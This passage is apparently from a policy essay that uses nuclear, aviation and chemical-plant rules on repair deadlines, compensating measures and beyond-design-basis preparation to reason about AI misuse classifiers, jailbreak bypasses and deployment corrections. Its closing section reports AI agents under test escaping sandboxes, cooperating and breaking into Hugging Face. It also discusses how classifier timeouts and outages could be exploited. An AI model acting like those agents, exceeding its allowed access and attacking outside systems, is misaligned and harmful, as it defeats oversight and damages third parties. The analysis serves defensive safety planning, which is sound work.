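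However, US regulations let companies make some changes to the licensing basis without the NRC's prior approval, and the NRC's *Timely Resolution of Issues Related to Tornado-Missile Protection* (2020) explained how this could apply to the tornado method. A company could adopt the method this way if the NRC had already approved it for that kind of analysis and the company met all the conditions attached. The industry had pushed for something like this. In a presentation, NEI (2019) argued that applying for approval wouldn't settle the cases in time and diverted staff unnecessarily.

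The NRC later set up a more general route for minor problems, the Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations. According to *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021), a problem qualifies only if it adds less than one case of core damage in 10 million years and less than one large early release in 100 million years. These limits are ten times stricter than the usual ones for a very small increase in risk. Specialists also have to consider whether the problem could cause new kinds of accident, make the consequences worse or weaken defence in depth.

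Two of the process's restrictions are especially relevant to AI. Companies have to calculate the risk without credit for compensating measures, so they can't make a weakness look harmless by promising to watch it closely. They also can't use the process for changes to security, because probabilistic risk assessment can't directly measure their effect. Plant security deals with deliberate attacks, so it is the part of nuclear regulation most like protection against misuse.

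### Where a low probability is not enough

Nuclear safety bodies have also had to decide how much weight to give a very low probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) expect designers of new reactors to "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause large or early releases. Under the IAEA's design requirements, an accident counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if designers can show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

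Under WENRA's 2013 report on the safety of new reactor designs, a designer can't claim practical elimination of an accident only because its calculated probability falls below a general cut-off, such as once in ten million years. Even when the probability is very low, the designer should add any further protection that is reasonably practicable. The IAEA's guidance is similar.

Such a small probability is reliable only if the model behind it includes every important way the accident could happen. If the engineers have overlooked one, the real probability could be far higher, and nobody will have enough operating experience to notice. Physical evidence is easier to check. Designers of the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel, rely on the quality of the steel, careful manufacturing and regular inspections, as well as estimates of how rarely such vessels break.

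Aviation has a stricter rule. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the US airworthiness standard for systems on large aircraft, a catastrophic failure has to be extremely improbable, which official guidance interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. It also must not result from a single failure, even if the aircraft maker can show that the part almost never breaks. The Federal Aviation Administration wrote the single-failure requirement into the standard in 2024, although its guidance had long told engineers to assume single failures regardless of their probability.

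The revised standard also covers faults that can go unnoticed for more than one flight, such as a broken backup system that pilots don't need until something else fails. When such a hidden fault and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer has to show that another layer of protection is impractical. The other failure must still be unlikely once the hidden fault is present, and the combined probability of the hidden faults that could make that failure catastrophic can't exceed one in 1,000. The manufacturer therefore can't leave the backup unreliable just because the main system hardly ever fails.

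An AI developer that relied on a single classifier to block a class of dangerous requests would struggle to meet a rule like this, because one bypass would leave no protection against those requests.

### The tornado precedent applied to a classifier

In the invented case with one attempt every 20 years, bypassing the classifier made catastrophes ten times as frequent, raising the rate to one in 2,000 years. That added 0.00045 catastrophes a year, which is 450 times the NRC's limit for a very small increase in core damage frequency and 45 times the largest increase it would normally consider. The comparison favors the developer, because each catastrophe in the example kills 10,000 people, while core damage may kill nobody.

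The bypass would meet the limit for a very small increase only if attempts occurred less than about once every 9,000 years. A developer is unlikely to have good evidence for such a rate. It could more plausibly reduce the other numbers, for example by showing that the bypass works only for minor requests or that an independent safeguard stops most of the people who use it.

At Harris, low likelihood helped justify a lasting weakness, but Duke also had to calculate an upper bound on the added risk, show that the other layers of protection were intact, and get an outside body to accept a formal change to the plant's requirements. A developer that leaves a known bypass open because attacks are rare has usually done little of this. Many AI developers could commission the calculation and the tests of their other safeguards, but they would still need someone with the authority to reject their case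 for leaving the bypass open.

That authority matters because the requirement changed after the gaps came to light, and a company that could change requirements on its own could excuse any weakness. The conditions at Harris limit this danger because Duke can't use the method to remove existing barriers. The later option of adopting the method without prior approval is less strict, but the NRC has still reviewed the method, and the company doesn't choose the conditions.

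### Whether this rewards breaking the rules

At a public meeting in September 2015, a member of the public worried that companies might abuse the grace period by invoking it at any time in the future (Keene, 2015, *Public Meeting Between U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff and Stakeholders*). The same person was troubled that inspectors and companies were still finding violations after the plants had been running for so many years. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* notes that the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, had already criticised the NRC in 1997 for failing to get companies to fix known safety problems promptly.

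The Harris decision treats companies unequally. A company that left out some required barriers may never have to build them, while one that paid to build them all can't use the method to remove any. The ban on removing barriers prevents protection from getting steadily worse, but it also means that only plants with gaps can benefit. A company planning a new plant might conclude that it is cheaper to miss a requirement and ask the NRC to accept the gap later. The NRC reduces that incentive by not allowing the method for new modifications, and a company couldn't be sure in advance that its gaps would turn out to be harmless.

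The industry replies that the money would do more good elsewhere. The NEI described these gaps as often costly to fix. The benefit of fixing them at Harris would have been tiny. Assuming core damage would cost $100 billion, eliminating the added risk would be worth about $2,300 a year, or $92,000 over 40 years. That would pay for little reinforced concrete at a nuclear plant. Zoulis and Kichline also accept that leaving a problem alone can be safer than costly or burdensome work to restore compliance.

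This is a good argument against building the barriers if the calculation is roughly right. It is a weaker argument that safety improves overall, because the calculation compares the plant with and without the barriers and leaves out what the company does with the money it saves. The NRC expects companies to use risk assessment to find where requirements should be tighter as well as where they can be looser. A company that uses it only to ask for relief saves money without making its plant safer.

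AI developers could make the same case for leaving a minor jailbreak open while they work on fixing a more serious one. The case would be more convincing if they named the more serious one and later showed that they had fixed it.

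## Running for a limited time without a safeguard

The tornado gaps at Shearon Harris may last as long as the plant does, but most faults in nuclear safety equipment last hours or days. Engineers also have to take pumps out of service to maintain them, and shutting down the reactor every time would be expensive. Regulators therefore let nuclear plants run for a limited time without some of their protection, and airlines and chemical plants have similar arrangements. Regulators can legitimately consider how rare accidents are when they set the time limit.

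### Repair deadlines at a reactor

A nuclear reactor's technical specifications include limiting conditions for operation, which US regulations define as the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If a plant falls below that level, the company must shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit until the plant meets the condition again. The time allowed for such an action, called its completion time, normally starts when staff discover the fault.

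The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* gives the example of a reactor with four accumulators, tanks that push water into the core if a large pipe breaks. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the nuclear reaction from restarting. The company has 72 hours to correct a wrong boron concentration in one tank, but only 24 hours if the tank is unavailable for any other reason. If it misses either deadline, it must shut down the reactor within 6 hours and lower its pressure within 12.

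A tank with too little boron can still deliver water, which may be why the company gets three times as long to fix it. In AI safeguard terms, the tank is degraded rather than unavailable. The specifications set a deadline, so the operators on shift don't have to estimate how likely a pipe break is over the next three days.

### Limits on the risk of one outage

A company that wants a longer completion time can ask the NRC to change its licence, using a probabilistic risk assessment to support the request. The NRC's *RG 1.177*, its regulatory guide on such requests, uses this formula:

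added probability of core damage = (frequency during the outage − normal frequency) × length of the outage

A matching formula covers large early releases. The guide's 2011 revision set these limits for a single outage:

| Change to the completion time | Added probability of core damage | Added probability of a large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 |
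| One time only | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 |
| One time only, with effective compensating measures | Less than 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

A second revision followed in January 2021, with the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

The limits in the 2011 guide were approximate. Besides meeting them, the company had to identify other equipment that it must not take out of service at the same time, and check the plant's overall condition before and during maintenance. It could not count a measure it was already relying on as compensation. The NRC also warned against depending too much on procedures and training to make up for missing equipment.

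The reason for an outage affects the calculation. If engineers take a healthy pump out of service for routine maintenance, its twin is as reliable as before. If the pump has failed, the twin may have the same defect, so analysts have to assume a higher chance that it will fail too. Similarly, a developer that takes a classifier offline for an update has no new reason to doubt its other safeguards. If it takes the classifier offline because of a jailbreak, it should check whether the jailbreak also gets past refusal training.

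### The invented case over three days

In the invented case with one serious attempt every 20 years, losing the safeguard added 0.00095 catastrophes a year. If the safeguard is missing for only three days, the added probability is:

0.00095 × 3/365 = 0.0000078, or about 7.8 in a million

The risk added by the outage is nearly eight times the 2011 limit for core damage, although it would meet the looser limit for a one-time outage with compensating measures. But an event that kills 10,000 people is more like a large early release, and the added risk is 78 times the ordinary limit for such a release and nearly eight times the looser limit.

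Developers could also use the formula to find how long an outage can be allowed to last. The table shows the result when the safeguard is absent and when a bypass has raised its probability of failure on demand from 5% to 50%.

| Limit on the added probability | Safeguard absent | Safeguard bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.8 days | 8.1 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.2 hours | 19 hours |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 55 minutes | 1.9 hours |

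If attempts came once every 2,000 years, all these times would be 100 times longer, and three days without the safeguard would meet even the strictest limit. A developer with good evidence that attempts are this rare could reasonably take longer over a repair. But if its estimate of the rate of attempts were ten times too low, it would allow itself ten times too long, and it would probably never discover the error.

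Some US nuclear plants use an industry method, NEI 06-09, to recalculate their completion times as conditions change. The method caps the extended time at 30 days, however small the calculated risk. By comparison, with one attempt every 2,000 years, the loosest limit in the table would let a developer run without the safeguard for more than a year.

Equipment can count as available in the risk model behind an extended deadline and still be inoperable, as the NRC tells its inspectors.

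Uncertainty is a further difficulty in applying the formula to AI. According to the 2011 guide, earlier studies found that uncertainty had relatively little effect on the results for completion times. During an outage, a plant faces the same kinds of accident as before with less protection, and engineers have operating data on how often equipment fails. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophic misuse, and an outage may attract attackers.

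### Conditions for airliners and chemical plants

Airliners often take off with something broken. Under 14 CFR 121.628, a US airline can allow this if the item is on a minimum equipment list that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved. The airline bases its list on a master list for that type of aircraft and can make it stricter but not more lenient. Equipment needed for airworthiness must work unless the airline's list allows otherwise.

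Each item has a repair category. Category A items have individual deadlines. Category B items need repair within 3 days, category C within 10 and category D within 120, not counting the day the fault is recorded. The list may also require mechanics to secure the broken part or pilots to follow a special procedure.

Some conditions on flying with broken equipment keep the crew out of situations where they would need it. An airline may be able to fly with a broken weather radar, but US rules don't let it send the aircraft where thunderstorms are expected if the flight is at night or under instrument flight rules. AI developers can't forecast attacks the way airlines forecast storms, but they can restrict what a model does. A developer whose biology classifier is down could stop the model from answering detailed questions about viruses until the classifier works again.

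Chemical plants use safety instrumented functions, automatic systems that detect a dangerous condition and bring the process to a safe state, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers sometimes have to bypass such a system to test or repair it. Under the international standard IEC 61511, the plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis finds that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. The standard also provides for a maximum repair time, and the plant needs a plan for reaching a safe state if the repair takes longer.

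The aviation and chemical rules both combine a time limit with conditions on how the aircraft or plant operates in the meantime. An AI developer that promised only to fix a classifier within three days would be setting a time limit without any such conditions.

### The objection to averaging over time

A short outage has a modest effect on annual risk because it covers a small part of the year. In the invented case, the chance of catastrophe with a working safeguard is 50 in a million each year. One three-day outage raises that to about 58 in a million, an increase of 16%. During those three days, however, a catastrophe is 20 times as likely as usual.

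Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is wary of relying on the annual figure. Its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025 edition) states that ONR doesn't generally accept short duration alone as a justification for temporary increases in risk from maintenance, emergencies or the disconnection of safety systems. It refers inspectors to the "time at risk" principle in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which calls for sufficient control of hazards at all times.

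British law requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must reduce it until the money, time or trouble needed for a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Even when a company calculates that a risk is below the limit society tolerates, it must still ask what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it.

The three-day outage adds 0.078 expected deaths. If a developer values preventing a death at $10 million, the expected harm is $780,000. John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested that the cost of preventing a harm becomes grossly disproportionate when it exceeds the expected harm multiplied by about two for low risks to the public, or about ten for higher ones. With a multiplier of ten, the developer should be willing to spend up to $7.8 million to remove the added risk during those three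 days.

The developer could count profit lost by blocking requests as a cost, but ONR doesn't consider whether a company can afford a measure. It also doesn't let a cost-benefit calculation settle the question alone. In this example, though, the calculation shows that even an outage too short to change the annual average much could justify spending a lot on a substitute.

Defenders of annual averages can fairly say that a death during a short outage is no worse than any other death. But even if only the total number of deaths matters, a company that could cheaply reduce that total during the outage has no excuse for not doing so. Using the average also assumes that an attack is no more likely while the safeguard is missing than at any other time. Attackers can choose when to act, and ONR, like the NRC in its process for minor problems, leaves security decisions out of its risk-informed framework.

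### How short outages add up

Limiting the length of each outage does nothing to limit the number of outages. The 2011 version of the NRC's guide acknowledged that technical specifications don't usually restrict how often a plant can use a completion time. Suppose a developer lets its safeguard stay down for up to three days at a time:

| Three-day outages per year | Days without the safeguard | Added catastrophes per year |
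|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0000078 |
| 12 | 36 | 0.000094 |
| 52 | 156 | 0.00041 |
| Continuous | 365 | 0.00095 |

With one outage a month, the added risk is more than nine times the largest annual increase in core damage frequency that the NRC would normally consider. A developer that restored the safeguard for one hour after every three-day outage would meet every deadline while leaving the model unprotected 98.6% of the time.

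For permanent changes to completion times at nuclear plants, the NRC therefore limits annual risk as well as the risk of each outage. Analysts multiply the frequency of outages by their average length to find how much of the year the equipment is unavailable. They then add up the risk from all the completion times the company wants to change. The company also monitors the equipment's performance, and if performance deteriorates, one remedy is to shorten the completion time again.

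The NRC can't apply the annual limits directly to a one-time change, because such a change doesn't permanently affect the plant's risk. This reasoning makes sense if the outage happens only once, but an AI developer could use it to avoid an annual limit by treating every classifier failure as a one-time event.

Repeated outages also affect whether a safeguard meets its specification. Suppose a classifier fails on 5% of misuse attempts while it is running and is down for a tenth of the year, with no substitute. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, it fails on 14.5% of them overall. The developer could honestly report good test results even though the safeguard's failure rate in use was nearly three times its rate in testing.

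A safeguard may be down for some time before anyone notices. If a pump fails at a random moment and staff test it once a month, the fault will go undetected for about two weeks on average. The completion time starts only when they find it. Similarly, a classifier could stop checking some requests after a software update without producing an error. A developer could find such faults sooner by regularly sending test requests that the classifier should block.

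### Several protections out at once

The NRC's guide warned that extending the completion times of several safety systems makes their outages more likely to overlap. This has a small effect on a plant's average risk, but the risk during an overlap can be large.

Several protections were out of service at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, when water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate on the night of 2 December 1984. The resulting reaction released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas, which killed thousands of people. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration system in June, largely to save money. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas had been on standby since October because the plant was storing the chemical but no longer making it. A flare tower for burning off gas was unusable because workers had removed a corroded section of pipe and hadn't replaced it.

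Accounts differ on how the water got in and how well the scrubber worked after operators turned it on. Neither the scrubber nor the flare was large enough for a release of that size, so the gas might have killed people even if both had been ready. Refrigeration would probably have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time.

Each outage could have seemed reasonable to someone who assumed the other protections were available. In June, managers could have argued that the plant still had a scrubber and a flare. By December that argument was wrong, even though the refrigeration system had not changed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reducing account monitoring because it has a good classifier, then later taking the classifier offline because it has account monitoring.

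### What to do with requests when a classifier is down

If a classifier stops responding, the developer's system can block each request, send it to a weaker model or let it through unchecked. The developer needs to choose in advance, because the system will start handling requests without the classifier before staff can discuss what to do.

Blocking every request prevents misuse but also shuts out honest users. A developer could block only dangerous topics, but without the classifier it needs another way to recognise them. A simple keyword filter might be enough for a few hours. It would block many harmless questions, and an attacker could evade it with code words, so the developer would have to test it before relying on it.

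Switching to a weaker model keeps the service running and gives attackers less help. In the invented case, suppose attempts using an unprotected weaker model succeed 0.2% of the time, twice the rate for the stronger model with a working classifier. Switching would add 0.00005 catastrophes a year, compared with 0.00095 if the stronger model stayed online without the classifier. The added probability of a catastrophe would reach one in a million after 7.3 days instead of 9.2 hours.

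An attacker can exploit even momentary classifier failures if the system lets unchecked requests through. Suppose the classifier times out on 0.1% of requests and the system answers those unchecked. This is equivalent to less than nine hours of downtime a year, but an attacker can keep resending a dangerous request. If the timeouts are random, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries goes unchecked is about 63%. Limiting how long the system can run without the classifier would not prevent this, so the system should block a request whose check times out or run the check again.

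### A rule for classifier outages

A time limit would need to start when the developer's records indicate the classifier stopped working, even if staff noticed later. The deadline should be set before any outage. In setting it, the developer could account for how rare misuse attempts are, with a cap like the nuclear industry's 30 days in case its estimate is badly wrong. Someone who isn't responsible for the product's revenue should have to approve any extension.

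The rule would also have to name a substitute and state how effective it must be. "Increased monitoring" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether it had failed. A usable rule might require the substitute to stop at least 80% of a fixed set of test attacks, and set a shorter deadline than it would for a substitute that stops 95%. US nuclear security rules are stricter and require substitutes to provide protection equivalent to what the plant has lost.

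When the deadline passes, the system should automatically stop answering the affected requests, just as a reactor must shut down when its completion time runs out. If staff had to decide, they would face pressure to allow one more day. The system should also stop early if the substitute fails, if another safeguard against the same misuse goes down, or if monitoring detects someone exploiting the outage. Developers can avoid some of these situations by not scheduling classifier maintenance for the day they release a new model or the week after someone publishes a jailbreak.

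Finally, the developer would have to log how many hours each safeguard was down over the past year and how many hours the outages overlapped. In the invented case, if the limit on added risk were one catastrophe in 100,000 years, the developer could run for about 92 hours a year without any protection. After using those hours, it would have to block the affected requests as soon as the classifier failed again. The log should also show which substitute was running, since an hour with the weaker model adds about a nineteenth of the risk of an hour with no protection.

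## Keeping a response for events beyond the design specification

Repair deadlines apply to safeguards designed for specified events, such as an emergency pump for a broken pipe or a classifier for a listed set of dangerous questions. These safeguards may not help in an event that the specification leaves out, either because nobody thought of it or because it seemed too unlikely. Nuclear engineers call such events beyond design basis. Rarity can be a legitimate reason to leave an event out of the design. But the NRC has rejected it several times since 1984 as a reason not to prepare for the event at all, and has made plants prepare to limit the damage.

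### How nuclear plants came to prepare for the unlikely

Over its life, a reactor will go through some minor upsets, such as a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly. The protection system responds with a scram, a rapid shutdown in which control rods enter the core. Engineers long considered a scram failure during such an upset very unlikely because the system has duplicate parts. But in February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator had to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then found that the same failure had happened unnoticed three days earlier.

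In 1984, the NRC issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on these failures, which it calls anticipated transients without scram (ATWS). Plants must have additional equipment that differs in design from the normal shutdown system, so that one defect is unlikely to disable both. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the United States, this equipment starts the backup water supply and shuts down the turbine.

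Another rule, 10 CFR 50.63, followed in 1988. It covers station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators. Each plant must be able to get through a blackout of a set length, commonly four or eight hours. The length depends on how many generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid connection fails and how long it would probably take to restore. A plant with a very reliable grid connection may therefore prepare for a shorter blackout, but it still has to prepare for one.

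After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to plan for losing a large part of the site to explosions or fire, for example after an airliner crash. It made this order a regulation in 2009. The requirement came from concern about deliberate attacks, but a company doesn't have to estimate how often attacks might happen before preparing for the damage.

The most recent requirements came from the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded most of its emergency power equipment. Three reactors melted down. US plants had prepared for blackouts lasting hours, but parts of Fukushima were without power for days. The NRC issued new orders in March 2012 and later based a general rule on them. Southeast Compact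 Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors* (2019) describes the rule, and NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) added it to the federal regulations as 10 CFR 50.155.

### What 10 CFR 50.155 requires

The rule in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires companies to assume that a severe natural event has simultaneously cut off all of the plant's alternating-current power and its normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away its heat. They must plan how to cool the reactor core and the pool that holds used fuel, and how to maintain the containment. The plan must work across the whole site, since a flood could hit several reactors at once, and must cover getting outside help for as long as the plant needs it.

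Companies need separate guidelines for explosions and fires that destroy large areas of the plant. The guidelines cover firefighting, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing the release of radioactive material. Companies must also train the staff who would carry out either kind of plan, and be able to monitor the water level in each fuel pool remotely.

Most plants meet the requirement for natural events with a strategy that the industry calls FLEX. Staff first rely on installed equipment that can run without the grid, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then bring out portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables stored on site. More equipment comes from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. A portable pump can push water through a hose whether a flood, an earthquake or an unforeseen fault disabled the installed pumps, so staff who know what has stopped working can respond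 without having predicted the cause.

The response still depends on some conditions. A flood that blocks the road to the storage building could stop workers from reaching the pump, and the pump is useless if nobody can reach the pipe it connects to. But the response depends much less on the cause of an event than the original safeguards do, so it can help with events the designers missed.

The duties shrink as the possible harm shrinks. When a company permanently shuts down a reactor and removes its fuel, it has to prepare only for problems with the fuel pool. Years later, the fuel may be cool enough that boiling water would protect it until outside help arrived. If the company's analysis shows this, it can drop most of the remaining duties. It can drop all of them once the used fuel has left the pool. At each step, the company has to show that less can go wrong or that it has more time to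 respond.

An AI developer could use the same principle to decide when to stop preparing for misuse. It could stop watching for misuse of a model after deleting every copy, but several years without a known incident would not justify stopping while the model is still online.

### How long the portable equipment may be unavailable

The rule sets no repair times for portable equipment, but the industry's guide to FLEX, NEI 12-06, does. It uses "N" for the amount of equipment a site needs, and generally calls for the site to keep one extra set of the main portable pumps and generators.

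| Condition of the portable equipment | Limit in NEI 12-06 |
|---|---|
| A set is out of service, but the site still has N, protected against its natural hazards | 90 days |
| A set is out of service, and the remaining N lacks protection against some of those hazards | 45 days |
| The site no longer has N | Start restoring it within 24 hours, and have substitutes in place within 72 hours |

Ninety days is long compared with the 72 hours that a reactor may get when a tank's water has too little boron. The guide bases the figure on plants' usual 12-week maintenance cycle rather than on a risk calculation for each plant, so that work on a spare pump doesn't displace more important repairs. If forecasters expect a hurricane while the equipment is out of service, the company should bring in a suitable replacement.

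So companies get some leniency because these events are rare. They can use portable equipment and repair a spare slowly, and they can change their plans without NRC approval if they show and document that they still comply. But the leniency mostly applies to spare equipment. When the site can no longer carry out its plan, staff must start fixing the problem within a day, even though the event the plan covers may not happen in the plant's lifetime.

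For an AI developer, the equivalent of N might be one tested way of cutting off a model within minutes. The developer could take its second method offline for a month of engineering work. If the only working method failed, the developer would have a reason to act the same day.

### The divided vote on floods and earthquakes

After Fukushima, the NRC asked US plants to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using current data and methods. Many of the original figures were decades old, and some of the new ones were higher. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required companies to account for the new figures in their plans. The NRC's five commissioners disagreed about this requirement. They approved the final rule three to two on 24 January 2019, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

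According to NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, the Commission removed the requirements to address the recalculated hazards and to hold drills, although drills remained part of an acceptable way to comply under NRC guidance. NRC staff had also drafted a requirement to integrate the new plans with the plants' existing emergency procedures.

The majority thought the NRC hadn't justified the stricter requirement for every plant. The agency's rules generally require it to show that a new requirement for existing plants is necessary for adequate protection, or that it would improve safety substantially and be worth its cost. In the majority's view, the NRC could examine the new hazard figures plant by plant and order changes where needed. Under the stricter requirement, a plant whose recalculated flood was slightly higher than the old one might have spent a lot of money for very little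 added safety.

Jeff Baran, who opposed the decision with Stephen Burns, objected that plants would have to prepare only for outdated hazards even though the NRC had newer estimates for their sites. He considered protection against the recalculated hazards a central lesson of Fukushima and did not think the NRC should leave it to case-by-case decisions.

The final rule requires companies to give the portable equipment reasonable protection only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's original design basis, even though the equipment is meant for events that overwhelm that design. A flood high enough to submerge the installed pumps could also submerge the portable ones, unless the company has stored them higher than the rule requires. The majority's approach can deal with this at plants where the NRC follows up on the new figures, but it gives less assurance than a general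 requirement because it depends on the NRC noticing the problem at each site and deciding to act.

All five commissioners could agree that plants needed some response, but they disputed how severe an event that response has to survive. AI developers face the same question with controls for stopping a model. A control that runs on the same computers as the model may be useless if the model, or someone using it, has taken over those computers.

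As of 10 July 2026, the recent rewriting of nuclear regulations had not changed the wording of 50.155, but it could still affect these duties indirectly. That month, the NRC proposed a definition of "design basis event", and 50.155 uses the design basis to set how well companies must protect their portable equipment. If future plants have a narrower design basis, companies will have to rely on the portable equipment for more events, while the rule may require less protection for it.

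### Limiting harm from a model already in use

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the nearest thing to a portable pump is control over access. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five ways of using that control once a model is in service:

| Type of correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block one account or a whole group |
| Limit frequency | Allow fewer answers per hour |
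| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers or let the model read less text at once |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit use of the model for high-stakes purposes |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model entirely, or destroy it |

A developer can also move users back to an older model that it considers safer. None of these steps requires the developer to understand the jailbreak. If someone has found a way to get instructions for a weapon, the developer can block the account, restrict biology questions or turn the model off before working out how the person did it.

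O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons for needing a response to unforeseen events even after careful testing. Tests can miss a danger, for example because it appears only when the model interacts with other systems. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when users give it new tools or find better ways to prompt it. A safeguard that met its specification at release may then face events its designers never considered.

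They illustrate this with an invented company that lets customers send its model many more requests per hour, which makes it possible to run autonomous agents, programs in which the model carries out long tasks by itself. Journalists later discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Another network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips, and nobody knows who is behind it. The company follows its existing emergency plan and restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. Identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions takes several more months.

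The exception for emergency services matters because withdrawing a model can itself cause harm. A hospital or power company may depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict access, and to arrange fallback systems. Their process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery. Most of the work comes during preparation, when the developer decides who has the authority to act and what would trigger a restriction.

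They also acknowledge that companies have reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a model. A developer that does so may lose money and damage its reputation while a competitor keeps selling. Decision-makers in an emergency will feel this pressure most when the evidence is still unclear. Deciding on the trigger for withdrawal beforehand doesn't remove these risks, but it makes delaying by asking for more evidence harder.

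*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes incident response guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and divide the response into four stages much like those of O'Brien and colleagues. Other jurisdictions have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but reporting an attack to the government doesn't in itself stop it.

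Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, than in limiting losses once an incident has started, which they compare to fire escapes. Prevention is better where it works, but a developer with a known jailbreak already has a gap in its prevention.

### When the response is worth most

In the invented case used earlier, people make a serious attempt to cause mass death with a model once every 20 years. Suppose an attempt needs the model's help for 60 days. Each day, the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the attackers and cutting them off, which ends the attempt. The chance that they get through all 60 days unnoticed is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

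| Safeguard | Expected deaths per year without a response | With the response |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| Bypassed | 5 | 0.23 |
| Absent | 10 | 0.46 |

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the response is worth about $4.8 million a year while the safeguard works and about $48 million a year once someone finds the bypass. A developer that leaves the bypass open therefore has ten times as much reason to maintain its response as it had before. If it argues that misuse is too rare to justify fixing the safeguard, and then cuts its monitoring staff on the same grounds, it removes the protection that made the first decision tolerable.

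How much to spend on the response still depends on how rare attempts are. If an attempt occurred only once in 2,000 years, the response would be worth about $480,000 a year while the bypass was open. That might pay for a simple way to cut off access, but not for a large team monitoring around the clock.

The example also depends heavily on the 60 days. If the bypass gives the attackers complete instructions in an hour, blocking their accounts the next morning achieves little, because the developer can't take the information back. The attackers might also open new accounts or switch to another company's model. This kind of response is most useful against long projects that keep needing the model's help. The developer has to depend on the safeguard that blocks the answer to prevent quick leaks of dangerous information.

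### When anyone can download the model

All of this assumes the developer controls the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

The developer can't ban, slow down or monitor people who use the model without an account on computers it doesn't run. It can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to install it. It can take the files off its website, but people who already have them can keep using and sharing them. Users can also remove the model's refusals with further training. In the invented case, this situation matches the bottom row of the table without the response, which has 10 expected deaths a year.

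Some partial responses remain. A cloud company that offers the model to its customers can restrict that service. Software companies can fix the flaws that the model is good at exploiting, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders more carefully. These measures reduce the harm without control over the model, but the developer doesn't carry them out and can't promise that anyone else will.

A developer planning to publish weights should therefore calculate the risk as if it could not respond after release. An argument that misuse is unlikely has to be much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model. If the estimated likelihood for a hosted model is too low, the developer can restrict the model the same day, but it can't recall published weights.

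This is not always a reason against publishing. If a model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do, a response would have little harm to limit. Publishing the weights also has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model closely. But the developer has to justify publishing by showing that the model's capabilities are limited, since it can't undo the release.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

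In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Although the incident did not involve human misuse, it is a useful test of how a developer responds when a safeguard is off and its substitute fails.

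The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI confirms in its technical report that it ran the test without the classifiers it uses for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. It also left out the standard instructions and automatic reviews that help constrain its products. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, caused most of the damage.

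The agents worked in sandboxes, environments separated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. This isolation was supposed to make up for the missing safeguards. It was what nuclear regulators would call a compensating measure. It failed because agents meant to work separately found ways to cooperate and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in supporting software. OpenAI had chosen its controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time, which didn't include this combination.

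OpenAI's security tools monitored its network and produced several alerts. But OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning in these tests. It had concentrated that kind of monitoring on its internal use of coding agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
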